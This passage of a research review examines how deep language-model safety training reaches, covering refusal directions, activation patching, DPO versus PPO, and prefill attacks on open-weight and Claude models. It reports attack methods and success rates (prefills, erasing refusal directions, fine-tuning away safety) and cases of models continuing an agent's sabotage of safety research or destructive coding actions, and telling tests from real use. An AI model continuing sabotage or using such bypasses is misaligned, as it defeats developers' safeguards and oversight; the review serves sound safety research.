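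These peaks come after layer 12, where Arditi and colleagues found the most effective refusal direction in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Both results can be right, because changing a signal may affect behaviour most at a different layer from the one where the signal is largest.

With reasoning SFT, the ratio in Llama and Qwen rose more gradually through the network, with no sharp peak. In all three models, the directions left by SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the one left by reasoning SFT. Adding reasoning to the example replies therefore changed the internal signal more than switching from SFT to a preference method did.

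Nguyen and colleagues conclude that reasoning SFT distributes refusal over more layers. It may instead move the decision to a later token. A model that assesses a request in writing has less need to settle on refusal by the end of the prompt, which is where Arditi and colleagues read their activations. If Nguyen and colleagues read activations there too, they would have missed a decision made during the reasoning. The Llama results count somewhat against this explanation, because that model didn't always write out its reasoning for direct harmful requests, yet its profile across layers was just as gradual.

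The team then used activation patching to test which layers affect refusal. They ran a harmful prompt, replaced the activations at layer $l$ with those from a harmless prompt, and calculated

$$\Delta_l=\frac{L_{\text{patched}}-L_{\text{harmful}}}{L_{\text{harmless}}-L_{\text{harmful}}}$$

where $L$ is the gap between the model's scores for the likeliest refusal token and the likeliest compliance token. A value of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it made the model respond as it would to the harmless prompt.

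The effect peaked in late layers for every method and model. In the SFT and ORPO versions of Llama, it was lowest at layer 12 and then rose gradually.

This is weak evidence that refusal is located in the late layers, because the method is biased towards them. The activations leaving the last layer at the current position determine the next token, so replacing them would give a value of 1 for almost any behaviour. A late peak shows that the information needed for a refusal is present by then, but the model may have computed it much earlier.

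A steering experiment supports this reading. The team added the refusal direction to a model's activations, either in the five or so layers where the direction was largest or in the five where patching had the greatest effect. On 250 WildJailbreak requests, steering the first set of layers cut attack success for Gemma after reasoning SFT from 36.0% to 17.2%, while steering the second cut it only from 38.0% to 32.8%. For Qwen after SFT, attack success fell from 32.8% to 5.6% with the first set and from 31.2% to 20.4% with the second, though steering the first set also halved the model's score on the knowledge questions. Each figure comes from a single run, but in both models steering was less effective in the layers with the largest patching effects.

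The components within the late layers also varied with the training method. In Llama, the largest effect came from an attention head in layer 30 that worked against refusal after SFT, and from the feed-forward network in layer 31 after reasoning SFT. After ORPO, several feed-forward networks shared the effect. In Qwen, feed-forward networks dominated under all three methods, so the architecture matters as well as the training. This analysis covered only the five layers with the largest patching effects in each model, and would have missed any important components in lower layers.

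### Comparing PPO with DPO

We can't use ORPO results as evidence about RLHF, and we may not be able to use DPO results either. Rafailov and colleagues showed that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum, but *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) proves that the two optima can differ. At the RLHF optimum, the margin $\beta m$ in the DPO loss equals the reward gap $\Delta r$ between a preferred and a rejected reply. If training then raises the log-probability of the preferred reply by $\epsilon$ and lowers that of the rejected one by $\epsilon$, $\beta m$ grows by $2\beta\epsilon$ and the DPO loss on that pair falls. With $\Delta r=1$, $\beta=0.1$ and $\epsilon=5$, the loss drops from 0.31 to 0.13, so the RLHF optimum is not the DPO optimum in this case.

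If many people labelled the same pair and some chose the other reply, their labels would limit this drift. When each pair has only one label, there is no such disagreement to limit it, so DPO can keep widening the gap between the two replies after RLHF would have stopped. The two methods can therefore produce different models from the same preferences.

In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences inside the network. They applied six algorithms to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and SmolLM3-3B. Besides PPO, DPO and ORPO, they tested SimPO, which is similar to DPO but uses no reference model; KTO, which learns from single replies labelled good or bad; and GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that scores each reply against others to the same prompt.

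The team then trained a linear classifier at each layer to tell preferred replies from rejected ones using the model's activations. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table gives the accuracy at the best layer, with that layer's number in brackets.

| Training | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 84.4% (11) | 89.0% (24) | 76.6% (19) |
| PPO | 84.7% (11) | 89.0% (22) | 76.6% (18) |
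| DPO | 80.3% (13) | 84.7% (20) | 76.7% (18) |
| SimPO | 84.6% (11) | 89.1% (24) | 76.6% (18) |
| ORPO | 78.6% (25) | 85.4% (22) | 76.9% (18) |
| GRPO | 94.6% (13) | 94.8% (20) | 81.8% (19) |
| KTO | 95.8% (24) | 97.0% (25) | 92.2% (22) |

PPO left the accuracy almost unchanged in all three models. DPO lowered it by about four points in Llama and Qwen but not in SmolLM. The best layer after DPO was two layers higher in Llama, four lower in Qwen and one lower in SmolLM, so there is no sign that DPO consistently moves preference information up or down the network.

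Sinha and colleagues attribute the drop to DPO rotating features the original model already had. They base this on a crosscoder, a network trained to describe the activations of two models with a shared set of features. This explanation is tentative because about 95% of the crosscoder's features were inactive by the end of training.

The contrast between PPO and DPO also has simpler possible causes. The two used different learning rates and different versions of the preference dataset, and each algorithm's classifiers learned from its own version. PPO may have changed the models very little, in which case their internal representations would have stayed the same whatever the algorithm. The comparison between DPO and SimPO is cleaner because they shared a dataset and a learning rate. Of those two, only DPO lowered the classifiers' accuracy.

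The study has little direct bearing on refusal. Its data covered general qualities of replies, and its starting models had already been through instruction tuning, so any refusal training came before the study's own training. That training changed only small add-on matrices in the attention modules, whereas Zong and colleagues found that feed-forward weights carried over more refusal. A classifier can only show that activations contain information, and the team did not test whether the models used it.

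### DPO's small weight changes

In an earlier paper, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) looked directly at how DPO affects a model's weights. They used DPO to train GPT-2-medium, a 24-layer OpenAI model from 2019, to produce less toxic text, with pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations of Wikipedia sentences as training data. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

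The explanation depends on how a feed-forward network works. In GPT-2-medium, each one computes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{4096} g(k_i\cdot x)\,v_i$$

where $x$ is the incoming activation, $g$ is a fixed non-linear function, and $k_i$ and $v_i$ are vectors of weights. Each $v_i$ makes certain words more likely, and $k_i$ determines how strongly the current text triggers it. Lee and colleagues found $v_i$ vectors that promoted insults and swear words.

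DPO left these toxic vectors and their triggers almost unchanged. Every set of weights in the model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version. Small adjustments across many earlier layers instead shifted the activation $x$ so that it triggered the toxic vectors less often. When the team strengthened the triggers of just seven toxic vectors, the toxicity score went back up to 0.458. They suggested that the changes were small and widely spread because training penalises departures from the original model, but they did not test this.

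Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, found this account incomplete. They repeated the DPO training on GPT-2-medium and three newer models, then set the 256 most toxic neurons in each original model to their average activation after DPO. This reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2-medium, 16.5% in Mistral-7B, 3.1% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B.

Most of DPO's effect on toxicity came from small shifts across all the feed-forward neurons. Between 52% and 58% of neurons moved away from toxicity and the rest moved towards it, with a net reduction. Copying over only the shifts away from toxicity brought the toxicity scores close to or below those after DPO. In Llama, this meant changing about 240,000 neurons.

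The net change was negligible in about the first ten layers and largest in the later ones. However, Yang and colleagues note that this trend may partly result from measuring toxicity along a direction taken from the final layer. Early layers could contribute in a form that doesn't yet align with that direction.

### What small weight changes imply about depth

The similarity figures are less decisive than they seem, because a value above 0.99 puts only a fairly loose limit on the change in direction. A vector with a cosine similarity of 0.99 to its original has turned by about 8 degrees, and its component at right angles to the original is about 14% of its length.

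Small changes can also add up across layers. For example, a toxic vector might stop firing once the activation has moved by 1 unit. If each of 24 layers moves the activation by 0.05 in the same direction, the total is 1.2, which is enough. The two studies found roughly this pattern, which is the opposite of safety that depends on a few layers. But a model could have equally small weight changes in layer 3 alone, so the size of the changes does not determine layer depth.

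A slight change to the weights also doesn't determine token depth, because every token position shares those weights and the change can affect a whole reply or only its start. Both toxicity studies averaged activations over 20 generated tokens, which hides any difference between the first token and the twentieth.

The results do show that a model can keep an ability from pretraining after DPO has made it stop using it. This helps explain why later fine-tuning or editing can bring the behaviour back. Toxicity is also an easier case than refusal, because a model can avoid a swear word by choosing another word, whereas refusing a request changes the whole reply.

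### Changes to the refusal direction

Post-training can change how a model represents refusal even if it changes the weights only slightly. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the base version of Llama-3.1-8B with Tülu 3 SFT, a version post-trained with SFT only, and with Meta's finished Instruct version.

The team used true and false statements to calculate a direction for truthfulness in each version, and also calculated one for refusal. The truthfulness directions were very similar across the three versions, and the base model's direction worked about as well in the post-trained models as their own did. The base model's refusal direction had little similarity to the other two.

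To test whether the refusal directions were interchangeable, the team erased each one while the Instruct model answered harmful requests and added it while the model answered harmless ones.

| Direction used on the Instruct model | Harmful requests refused after erasing it | Harmless requests refused after adding it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 0% |
| From the base model | 95% | 8% |
| From the SFT model | 36% | 98% |
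| From the Instruct model | 1% | 100% |

The base model's refusal direction had almost no effect on the Instruct model. It partly transferred to the SFT model, where adding it raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 85%, but erasing it left refusals of harmful requests at 99%. Post-training thus seems to build a largely new signal for refusal while keeping the one for truthfulness. The team found the same limited transfer in a small Qwen model and in Gemma-2-9B.

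Erasing a model's own direction reduced refusals of harmful requests to 1% in the Instruct model but only to 79% in the SFT model. The Instruct model was not built from Tülu 3 SFT, and the two developers used different data, so the gap doesn't establish that preference training makes refusal depend more on a single direction. Du and colleagues also counted only refusal phrases at the beginning of a reply, so these figures don't measure token depth.

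### The missing comparison

Nobody appears to have trained the same model with PPO-based RLHF and with DPO on matched safety data, and then measured both token depth and layer depth. Sinha and colleagues come closest on the choice of algorithms, but they measured neither refusal nor token depth. Nguyen and colleagues studied refusal directly but didn't run a prefill test or measure per-token KL divergence. They left out PPO because the model generates its own replies during PPO training, so the data can't fully match those of a method that learns from fixed examples.

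Such a study would need tight control over the data, because DPO's results vary widely even with the same loss function. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) trained two base models with DPO on the same safety dataset and tested them on AdvBench. A classifier judged 45.2% of the Mistral-7B model's replies safe, compared with 78.3% for Llama-3-8B. Cutting both replies in each training pair to the length of the shorter one raised the figures to 82.1% and 87.3%. The paper attributes Mistral's large gain to safe and unsafe replies usually differing near the start. The test prompts were plain requests, so the gain could come entirely from better openings.

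To compare the methods fairly, researchers could start both from the same SFT model and train PPO's reward model on the pairs that DPO uses. They would also have to compare versions that had moved equally far from the starting model, since otherwise one method's safety behaviour might look deeper only because its training had changed the model more. They could then run prefill tests of several lengths and repeat the layer experiments at both the first token and later positions in the reply.

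The theories of shallow alignment give a reason to expect DPO to affect the later part of a reply more than PPO does, because DPO trains on rejected harmful replies that a model would rarely generate during PPO training.

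## How widely does the pattern hold across open-weight and commercial models?

In nearly every open-weight model researchers have tested, refusal breaks down once someone supplies the start of a harmful answer. There is much less evidence on commercial models. The most detailed comes from measurements of Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic has since retired, and most outsiders can't run the same test on newer Claude models.

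### Refusal at increasing depths

In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tracked how refusal changes as the supplied opening gets longer. They tested nine open-weight models and Claude Sonnet 4 with openings of up to 2,500 tokens. Well-aligned models rarely write harmful answers that long, so the team fine-tuned one of OpenAI's GPT models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service to produce them. The fine-tuned model answered every request in four benchmarks (AdvBench, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and HEx-PHI), and its answers averaged more than 3,500 tokens.

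For a test at depth $d$, the team gave a model the request and the first $d$ tokens of the matching harmful answer, then searched the model's next 50 tokens for stock refusal phrases. With no tokens supplied, refusal rates on AdvBench were close to 100%. With 25 tokens, the rates fell below 10% for several open-weight models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, one of the newest models tested. The rates approached zero with longer openings. At 500 tokens, Gemma-2-9B-it refused 1.3% of HEx-PHI requests, 0.4% of AdvBench requests and none in the other two benchmarks.

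Claude Sonnet 4 seems to have kept refusing a little longer, but it refused fewer than 25% of AdvBench requests at a depth of 100 tokens. At greater depths it refused roughly 0% to 15% of requests, depending on the benchmark.

This method checks whether a model refuses, not whether its answer is harmful. A model that rambles uselessly without refusing counts as a failure, and so does one that stops answering after the 50th token. The 50-token window could greatly inflate the failure rate. If a model has a 5% chance of stopping at the end of each 20-token sentence, it would stop within 50 tokens only about 10% of the time, but within 1,000 tokens about 92% of the time. Phrase matching can also make the opposite error and count a harmful answer as a refusal because it contains words such as "I cannot". Qi and colleagues used a stricter standard for harm, and by that standard Llama-2-7B-Chat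 gave harmful answers only about half the time after a similar opening.

Zong and colleagues used one of the nine models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, as their example of a network without safety training, so its failure can't show that such training is shallow.

Models that perform similarly under prefill attacks can also differ widely under other attacks. Zhang and colleagues tested five models on 50 AdvBench requests, using four standard attacks that change only the user's prompt. The average success rate was 47% for Llama-2-7B-Chat, 72% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 76.5% for Gemma-2-9B-it, 95% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 98% for Ministral-8B-Instruct. Under long prefills, these models would have looked about equally unsafe.

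### Fifty open-weight models

*Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026), from the non-profit research institute FAR.AI, is the broadest survey. It covers 50 models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta, Moonshot AI, OpenAI and Z.ai. Some are base versions of Llama 3, which have had no refusal training, and many others are different sizes of the same model, so the survey includes considerably fewer than 50 separate tests of safety training.

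Their main benchmark, ClearHarm, contains 179 plainly harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They devised 23 prefill strategies and wrote five versions of each for every request, making 115 attempts per request.

Two classifier models assessed each reply without seeing the prefill. One scored from 0 to 5 how far the reply would help someone cause harm, and the other labelled the reply as harmful or not. An attempt counted as a success only if the reply scored 4 or 5 and was labelled harmful. This is a strict threshold for a single reply and would exclude most vague or half-hearted answers.

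From these judgements the team calculated two attack success rates. Let $S(r,a)$ be 1 if any of the five versions of strategy $a$ succeeds on request $r$, and 0 otherwise. With $R$ as the set of requests,

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{best}}=\max_a\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r\in R}S(r,a),\qquad \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{any}}=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r\in R}\max_a S(r,a)$$

The first is the rate for the single strategy that works best on a given model. The second is the share of requests on which at least one strategy works.

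Struppek and colleagues examined six large recent models most closely. The best-strategy rate was over 90% for DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2-Thinking, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-Next Instruct, and 74% for Z.ai's GLM-4.7. Qwen3-Next Thinking, a reasoning model from Alibaba, was much more resistant, at about 32%. The any-strategy rate was close to 100% for the other five models and 75% for Qwen3-Next Thinking.

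### How repeated attempts raise the figures

Both rates count a request as a success if any of several attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is $1-(1-p)^n$.

| Chance of success on each attempt | At least one success in 5 | At least one success in 115 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 68.5% |
| 2% | 9.6% | 90.2% |
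| 5% | 22.6% | 99.7% |
| 20% | 67.2% | over 99.9% |

A model can therefore have an any-strategy rate near 100% and resist 19 attempts out of 20. The any-strategy rate may still be the right figure for someone worried about misuse, because a person who has downloaded a model can try as often as they like without having an account blocked. The chance of success on one attempt is more informative about token depth.

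Struppek and colleagues allowed for this by also sending each request 115 times without a prefill. DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests, so prefills could add at most 17 percentage points on this measure. If all requests were equally likely to succeed, a success rate of about 1.5% per attempt would produce that 83%. If they differed, the average rate would have to be higher. Prefills made a much bigger difference to Kimi-K2-Thinking and Qwen3-Next, which refused most often without them.

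Across the six models, the most effective strategy succeeded 73.7% of the time on average, while a generic compliant opening averaged 19.6%, even with five versions to choose from. After the generic opening, the models must usually have recovered or given an answer of little use. This also complicates the strictest account of shallow safety, because if safety training affected only the first few tokens, almost any opening that replaced them should work. However, four of the six were reasoning models with the prefill at the start of their reasoning, so they had many more tokens in which to change course than an ordinary chatbot would.

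### Does size help?

Larger models were no safer in this survey. Within the Llama 3, Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss families, the any-strategy rate was similar at every size. In the Qwen3-2507 Thinking family, the larger models were more vulnerable. Struppek and colleagues suggest that training data and the alignment process matter more than the number of parameters.

The comparison could easily have missed a moderate benefit from size, because most of the rates were already close to 100%. As the table shows, a small model that fails on 20% of attempts and a large one that fails on 5% would both have rates above 99% after 115 attempts. The study is good evidence that size alone doesn't make a model safe against a persistent attacker, but it doesn't show whether larger models resist a single attempt more often.

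The team also tested versions of three models whose refusals other people had removed by editing the weights, which helps to separate resistance from the limits of the benchmark. With five attempts per request and no prefill, these versions gave harmful answers to 78.2% of requests for Qwen3-Next Thinking, 91.6% for Qwen3-Next Instruct and 98.3% for gpt-oss-120b. Even with refusal largely gone, Qwen3-Next Thinking failed to give a sufficiently helpful harmful answer to about a fifth of the requests. The unedited model's 75% any-strategy rate is close to the edited version's 78.2%, so there is little sign that it resists someone who can try every strategy. But the best single strategy, also with five attempts, reached only about 32%, which is far enough below the edited version's rate to suggest that the model's safety training still works after a prefill.

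### Two places to begin in a reasoning model

A reasoning model writes out its thinking before its answer, so a supplied opening, or prefill, can go in either. When Struppek and colleagues put the prefill at the start of gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, the any-strategy rate was 25%. The model usually explained briefly why it couldn't help and then refused. When they bypassed the reasoning and put the prefill in the final answer, the rate was at least 99% for both sizes of gpt-oss. The placement of the prefill probably also explains why gpt-oss-120b did so badly in the tests by Zhang and colleagues.

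Bypassing the reasoning made gpt-oss-120b less capable, cutting its score on a mathematics benchmark from 96.2% by 10 to 54 percentage points under nearly all the strategies. Answers to harmful requests that mainly need factual recall would suffer less. Prefills that imitated a model's own style of reasoning could also overcome much of the resistance. One reached a 92.2% success rate on gpt-oss-120b without the same loss of ability, and others reached 54.8% and 83.8% on Qwen3-Next Thinking.

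In the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Qwen3, successful prefills typically produced harmful content in the reasoning, and a refusal often followed in the final answer. Struppek and colleagues counted these cases as successes for the attacker, which is reasonable for an open-weight model because whoever runs it can read the reasoning. But a refusal after a long stretch of harmful text is safety behaviour very late in the output, so the same reply can also count as evidence against the claim that safety training affects only the first few tokens.

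For reasoning models, any measure of how many tokens deep safety goes needs to specify whether the count starts at the reasoning or at the answer. The results for gpt-oss suggest that much of its refusal depends on assessing the request first, and that its safety is weak when it has to continue an answer it never assessed.

### What failure under prefill can establish

If a model's safety training were shallow in tokens, we would expect the model to keep answering after a harmful opening. But the aligned model's refusal rate alone can't show how much difference training makes at a given depth. Suppose an aligned model gives a harmful answer half the time after 25 supplied tokens. If its base model does so 95% of the time, safety training has nearly halved the rate, so its effect reaches past token 25. If the base model also does so half the time, training has made no difference at that depth.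 Neither survey makes this comparison at each depth.

A longer prefill also changes both how far the model is into its reply and how much harmful text it has to continue. Claude Sonnet 4 might refuse less at 100 tokens than at the start because the effect of its safety training fades with distance. It might equally have learned to infer from the text so far what kind of conversation it is in, and 100 tokens of willing assistance are strong evidence of one in which the assistant helps. A test that put 100 harmless tokens before the first harmful one would help to distinguish these explanations. Struppek and colleagues list the effect of prefill length as future work.

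Zhang and colleagues describe Claude Sonnet 4 as a strongly "deeply-aligned" model that still fails, but at a later point. Its refusal rates are consistent with that description, but they aren't enough to determine whether Anthropic trained it to recover from harmful openings or its ordinary refusals are more persistent.

Harm can be detectable in a model's internal activations even when the model fails to refuse. In the open-weight models, Zhang and colleagues could still detect harmful text from these activations thousands of tokens into a reply, and they built a defence on this. These models seem to register harmful text but fail to act on it, which a test of refusals alone would miss.

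### Why outsiders can see less of a closed model

Researchers need the base model and its full set of next-token probabilities to compute per-token KL divergence, and outsiders generally have neither for closed models. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, needed non-public access to obtain the probabilities that Claude assigned to certain tokens. Even those probabilities would not be enough to draw a curve like Qi and colleagues' for Llama-2, because there would be no base model to compare them with.

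Other restrictions affect tests that use only the text of a reply. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 return an error when customers change the settings that control random sampling. Testers therefore can't repeat what Qi and colleagues did with Llama-2-7B-Chat, which was to vary those settings until some replies happened to start without a refusal. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 always reason before answering, and Anthropic never returns the raw reasoning. Outside testers can't see the first tokens these models produce, so they can't tell whether a refusal at the start of the visible answer came early or late in the full output.

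Filters around a model create a different problem because their effects can look like the model's own behaviour. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, but Anthropic runs safety classifiers on requests to Fable 5 and on its replies as it writes them. If a classifier stops a reply at token 200, the user may think the model refused deep into its answer, although the model might have continued to the end without the filter. The interface marks such stops with a special code, so a careful tester can separate many of them from the model's own refusals.

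The classifiers can also change which model is answering. In the set-up that Anthropic tested, a request that triggered Fable 5's classifiers went to Claude Opus 4.8. In about 440 automated investigations that tried to elicit misuse, more than half of the transcripts included such a switch. Fable 5 appeared less susceptible to misuse than Opus 4.8 in these tests, but the result comes from a combination of two models and several classifiers, so it can't be attributed to Fable 5's weights alone.

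Later releases are similar. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic set the classifiers with a wider safety margin and accepted that they would block some harmless uses. For Opus 5, Anthropic found that safety instructions in the claude.ai system prompt improved the handling of harmful requests, compared with the API without a system prompt. These measures protect users and the public however far into a response the model's safety training reaches, so they also make that depth harder to observe from outside.

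Zhang and colleagues undid a GPT model's safety training by fine-tuning the model, so outsiders can do this to closed models as well as open-weight ones. For both kinds of model, whether fine-tuning can undo safety training is a separate question from how many tokens into a response that training has an effect.

### How Claude's prefill feature came and went

For years, Claude was the obvious commercial model for a prefill test because Anthropic encouraged customers to write the start of Claude's replies. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, an undated documentation page whose example uses a June 2024 model, calls this a "powerful technique". The page recommends it for producing data in a fixed format, skipping introductory remarks and keeping the model in character during role play, none of which relates to avoiding refusals.

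On 15 January 2025, Anthropic extended support for prefilling Claude's replies to requests that use external tools. Claude Sonnet 4 came out that May, and prefilling made the measurements by Zhang and colleagues possible. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 without prefilling and gave no reason in the launch note.

Anthropic reports that this kind of prefill is not generally available to outside users for Opus 4.6 or any newer model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, launched on 9 June 2026, return an error if a customer tries it. When Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5 on 7 October, it warned that prefills written for Haiku 4.5 could also produce an error.

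Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that users of recent models can also no longer edit the messages, tools or system prompt around a saved block of reasoning. The rule applies to new accounts on Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and to all accounts on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Its stated purpose is to prevent distillation, or training another model on Claude's outputs, but it also makes it harder for outside researchers to test how Claude behaves after someone has altered the conversation.

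### Why removing the feature leaves the model unchanged

A model's weights determine the probability $\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$ of each next token, given the request $x$ and the reply so far, $y_{<t}$. A prefill sets $y_{<t}$. An interface that rejects prefills restricts who can do this, but it doesn't change the probabilities that follow a given opening, so a model that would have continued a harmful answer before the restriction would still continue it afterwards.

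A model's own earlier output can also act as a harmful prefill. A prompt may lead the model to begin an answer it should have refused, or random sampling may occasionally produce such a beginning. An AI agent may take a harmful action early in a long task and must then either continue or stop.

Anthropic's restriction on prefilling is still useful because it blocks the easiest and most reliable attack for someone who can reach the model only through Anthropic's interface. Open-weight developers have no equivalent protection. Struppek and colleagues noted in February 2026 that several providers' interfaces supported prefilling, so the protection is far from universal.

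Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4 on 15 June 2026, although researchers can apply for continued access. Most outsiders can't independently repeat the measurements by Zhang and colleagues on that model or run them on the models that replaced it. They have to rely on Anthropic and on evaluators with special access.

### Prefill results for Claude Mythos 5

Outside customers could no longer prefill Claude's responses, but Anthropic's internal tests confirm that the weakness remained. Anthropic found Mythos 5 "somewhat more vulnerable than other recent Claude models" to prefill attacks. The model was also more likely to continue supplied text in which it appeared to have misbehaved on its own initiative. Anthropic did not consider this entirely new or actively dangerous.

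Anthropic distinguishes two kinds of prefill. In a partial-turn prefill, the tester writes the start of a reply and the model has to finish it, as in the open-weight studies. In a full-turn prefill, the tester inserts complete earlier replies that the model did not write, and the model begins a new one. Anthropic describes the partial-turn version as more powerful.

Its published comparison concerns the full-turn version. In an automated audit of about 2,900 investigations per model, another AI model acted as the user and a third scored the results. Mythos 5 was about as susceptible as Claude Sonnet 4.6, and more so than Opus 4.8 or the earlier Claude Mythos Preview. The model starts each new reply itself, so it can open with a refusal. A high score therefore shows that a model follows the example of earlier misbehaviour in the conversation. This is relevant to safety, but it is little evidence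 of how many tokens into a single reply the model's refusals last.

Part of the difference might also arise because Mythos 5 refuses less often in general. With no extra safeguards, it refused 90.25% of requests for malicious coding work, compared with 95.24% for Opus 4.8 and 95.41% for Mythos Preview. A model that refuses slightly less often under ordinary conditions would probably also refuse less often after a prefill, even if its safety training were just as deep.

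The UK AI Security Institute came closer to testing whether a model can stop partway. It gave a pre-release version of Mythos 5 records of work in which an AI research agent had already begun to sabotage safety research. Mythos 5 actively continued the sabotage 14% of the time, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% each for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's card, Mythos 5 did not compromise safety research in the Institute's unprompted tests.

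These rates are low compared with those in the open-weight studies, but the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. The Institute supplied a series of actions by an agent, whereas the open-weight studies supplied the beginning of an answer to a harmful question. A model that quickly abandons sabotage can still complete a dangerous set of instructions. The Institute also cautions that such situations may never arise in real use, and that all the models it tested could distinguish its scenarios from real deployments when asked to. A model might behave better in a scenario it identifies as a likely test.

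The results show that depth, in this broader sense, can get worse from one model to the next. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as the most capable model it had trained, and the Institute found it several times more likely than its predecessors to continue the sabotage. This is consistent with the open-weight survey, in which larger models were no harder to steer into unsafe behaviour.

Results can depend on which model wrote the supplied text. In other experiments, Anthropic cut off real coding sessions just before a destructive action and let models continue them. Each model tended to do worse on sessions it had produced itself. Anthropic attributes this to selection, since those sessions were chosen because that model had misbehaved in them, and it therefore averaged the results over sessions from several models. Zhang and colleagues took all their openings from one fine-tuned GPT model, so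 their rates for Claude or Llama might have differed with text in those models' own styles.

### Later Claude, GPT-6 and Gemini 4 models

Anthropic followed Mythos 5 with versions 5.1 in September 2026 and 5.2 in November 2026. Mythos 5.1 had mixed results compared with Mythos 5 on Anthropic's standard safety tests. The Opus 5 system card reports that the model handled long conversations about as well as Opus 4.8. Anthropic also reported that Sonnet 5 performed similarly to Sonnet 4.6, but raised concerns about a request's purpose earlier in the conversation. These tests cover ordinary requests and conversations, so they can't show whether the models would stop if a response began harmfully.

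The same caution applies to comparisons between developers. The UK AI Security Institute and the non-profit Meridian Labs ran Petri, an open-source auditing tool, on models from several companies. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 tied with other recent Claude models for the best results on nearly all of the audit's six measures. The measures include cooperation with misuse and deception of users, but none covers susceptibility to prefill.

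How deep safety goes in OpenAI's GPT-6 and Google's Gemini 4 models is still an open question. The closest evidence comes from the same companies' open-weight models, gpt-oss and Gemma-2-9B-it, in which refusal collapsed under prefill. But those models are smaller and older, and the companies may train their commercial models differently, so these results don't establish whether GPT-6 and Gemini 4 share the weakness.

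### How far commercial training goes beyond RLHF and DPO

Even a clear result for a commercial model would be hard to attribute to RLHF or DPO. Anthropic, for example, describes Mythos 5's training only briefly. After pretraining, the company trained the model extensively to make its behaviour match a published document that sets out the values and conduct Anthropic wants from Claude. Contract workers choose between replies, which produces the kind of data that RLHF and DPO use, and they also test models for weaknesses.

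Anthropic also trained Mythos 5 with a large amount of reinforcement learning on tasks, including coding problems where automatic graders reward working solutions rather than replies a person would prefer. We can't tell from that description which stage taught the model to refuse, or whether the training data included replies that start badly and then recover.

OpenAI's published reward for GPT-5, described by Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., scores the safety of the final answer, so it can penalise harm that appears late in a reply. Reasoning models such as gpt-oss also learn to assess a request before answering. These methods could make safety deeper than the standard recipe does, and they may have helped gpt-oss and Qwen3-Next Thinking resist some prefills. Claude's mixed results show that a long and varied training process doesn't guarantee deep safety.

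### Strength of the evidence by model group

The table rates the evidence that a model's safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of its reply. Evidence that a group of models is vulnerable to prefill attacks can be much stronger than this.

| Model group | Type of evidence | Strength of evidence for shallow token depth |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat and the aligned Gemma-7B | Comparison with the base model at each token, plus prefill tests on the Llama model | Strong for a large early effect, though some safety remains later in the reply |
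| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | The same two methods, from one study | Moderate, with a more gradual decline |
| Other open-weight chat models up to 2025 | Prefill tests across many families and sizes | Moderate, because the tests lack a base-model comparison at each depth |
| Open-weight reasoning models | Prefill tests in the reasoning and in the final answer | Mixed, with some resistance when the model can reason first |
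| Claude Sonnet 4 | One prefill study that counted refusal phrases | Moderate to weak |
| Claude Mythos 5 and recent Opus models | Anthropic's own audits and one outside test of continued sabotage | Weak, because the published figures measure related behaviour |
| GPT-6 and Gemini 4 models | Only indirect evidence from older open-weight models by the same developers | Too little to judge |

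## Can safety training be made to last through the whole reply?

Developers can make refusal last much further into a reply than standard training does, and one effective method needs only a few hundred extra examples. The improvement shrinks when the harmful text is longer than in training or appears in a different part of the reply. Few of these methods have been tested against attackers who knew how they worked, and some make models refuse many more harmless requests.

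### Training a model to recover

Ordinary refusal data don't show a model what to do once a harmful answer has begun. Qi and colleagues added examples that do. Each combines a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. The model sees the request and the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer, and learns to continue with the refusal. The resulting text breaks off and turns into a refusal without any transition, so people who write example replies would rarely produce it. The training objective is

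$$\min_\theta\ \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(r\mid x,h_{\le k})\big]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\big]$$

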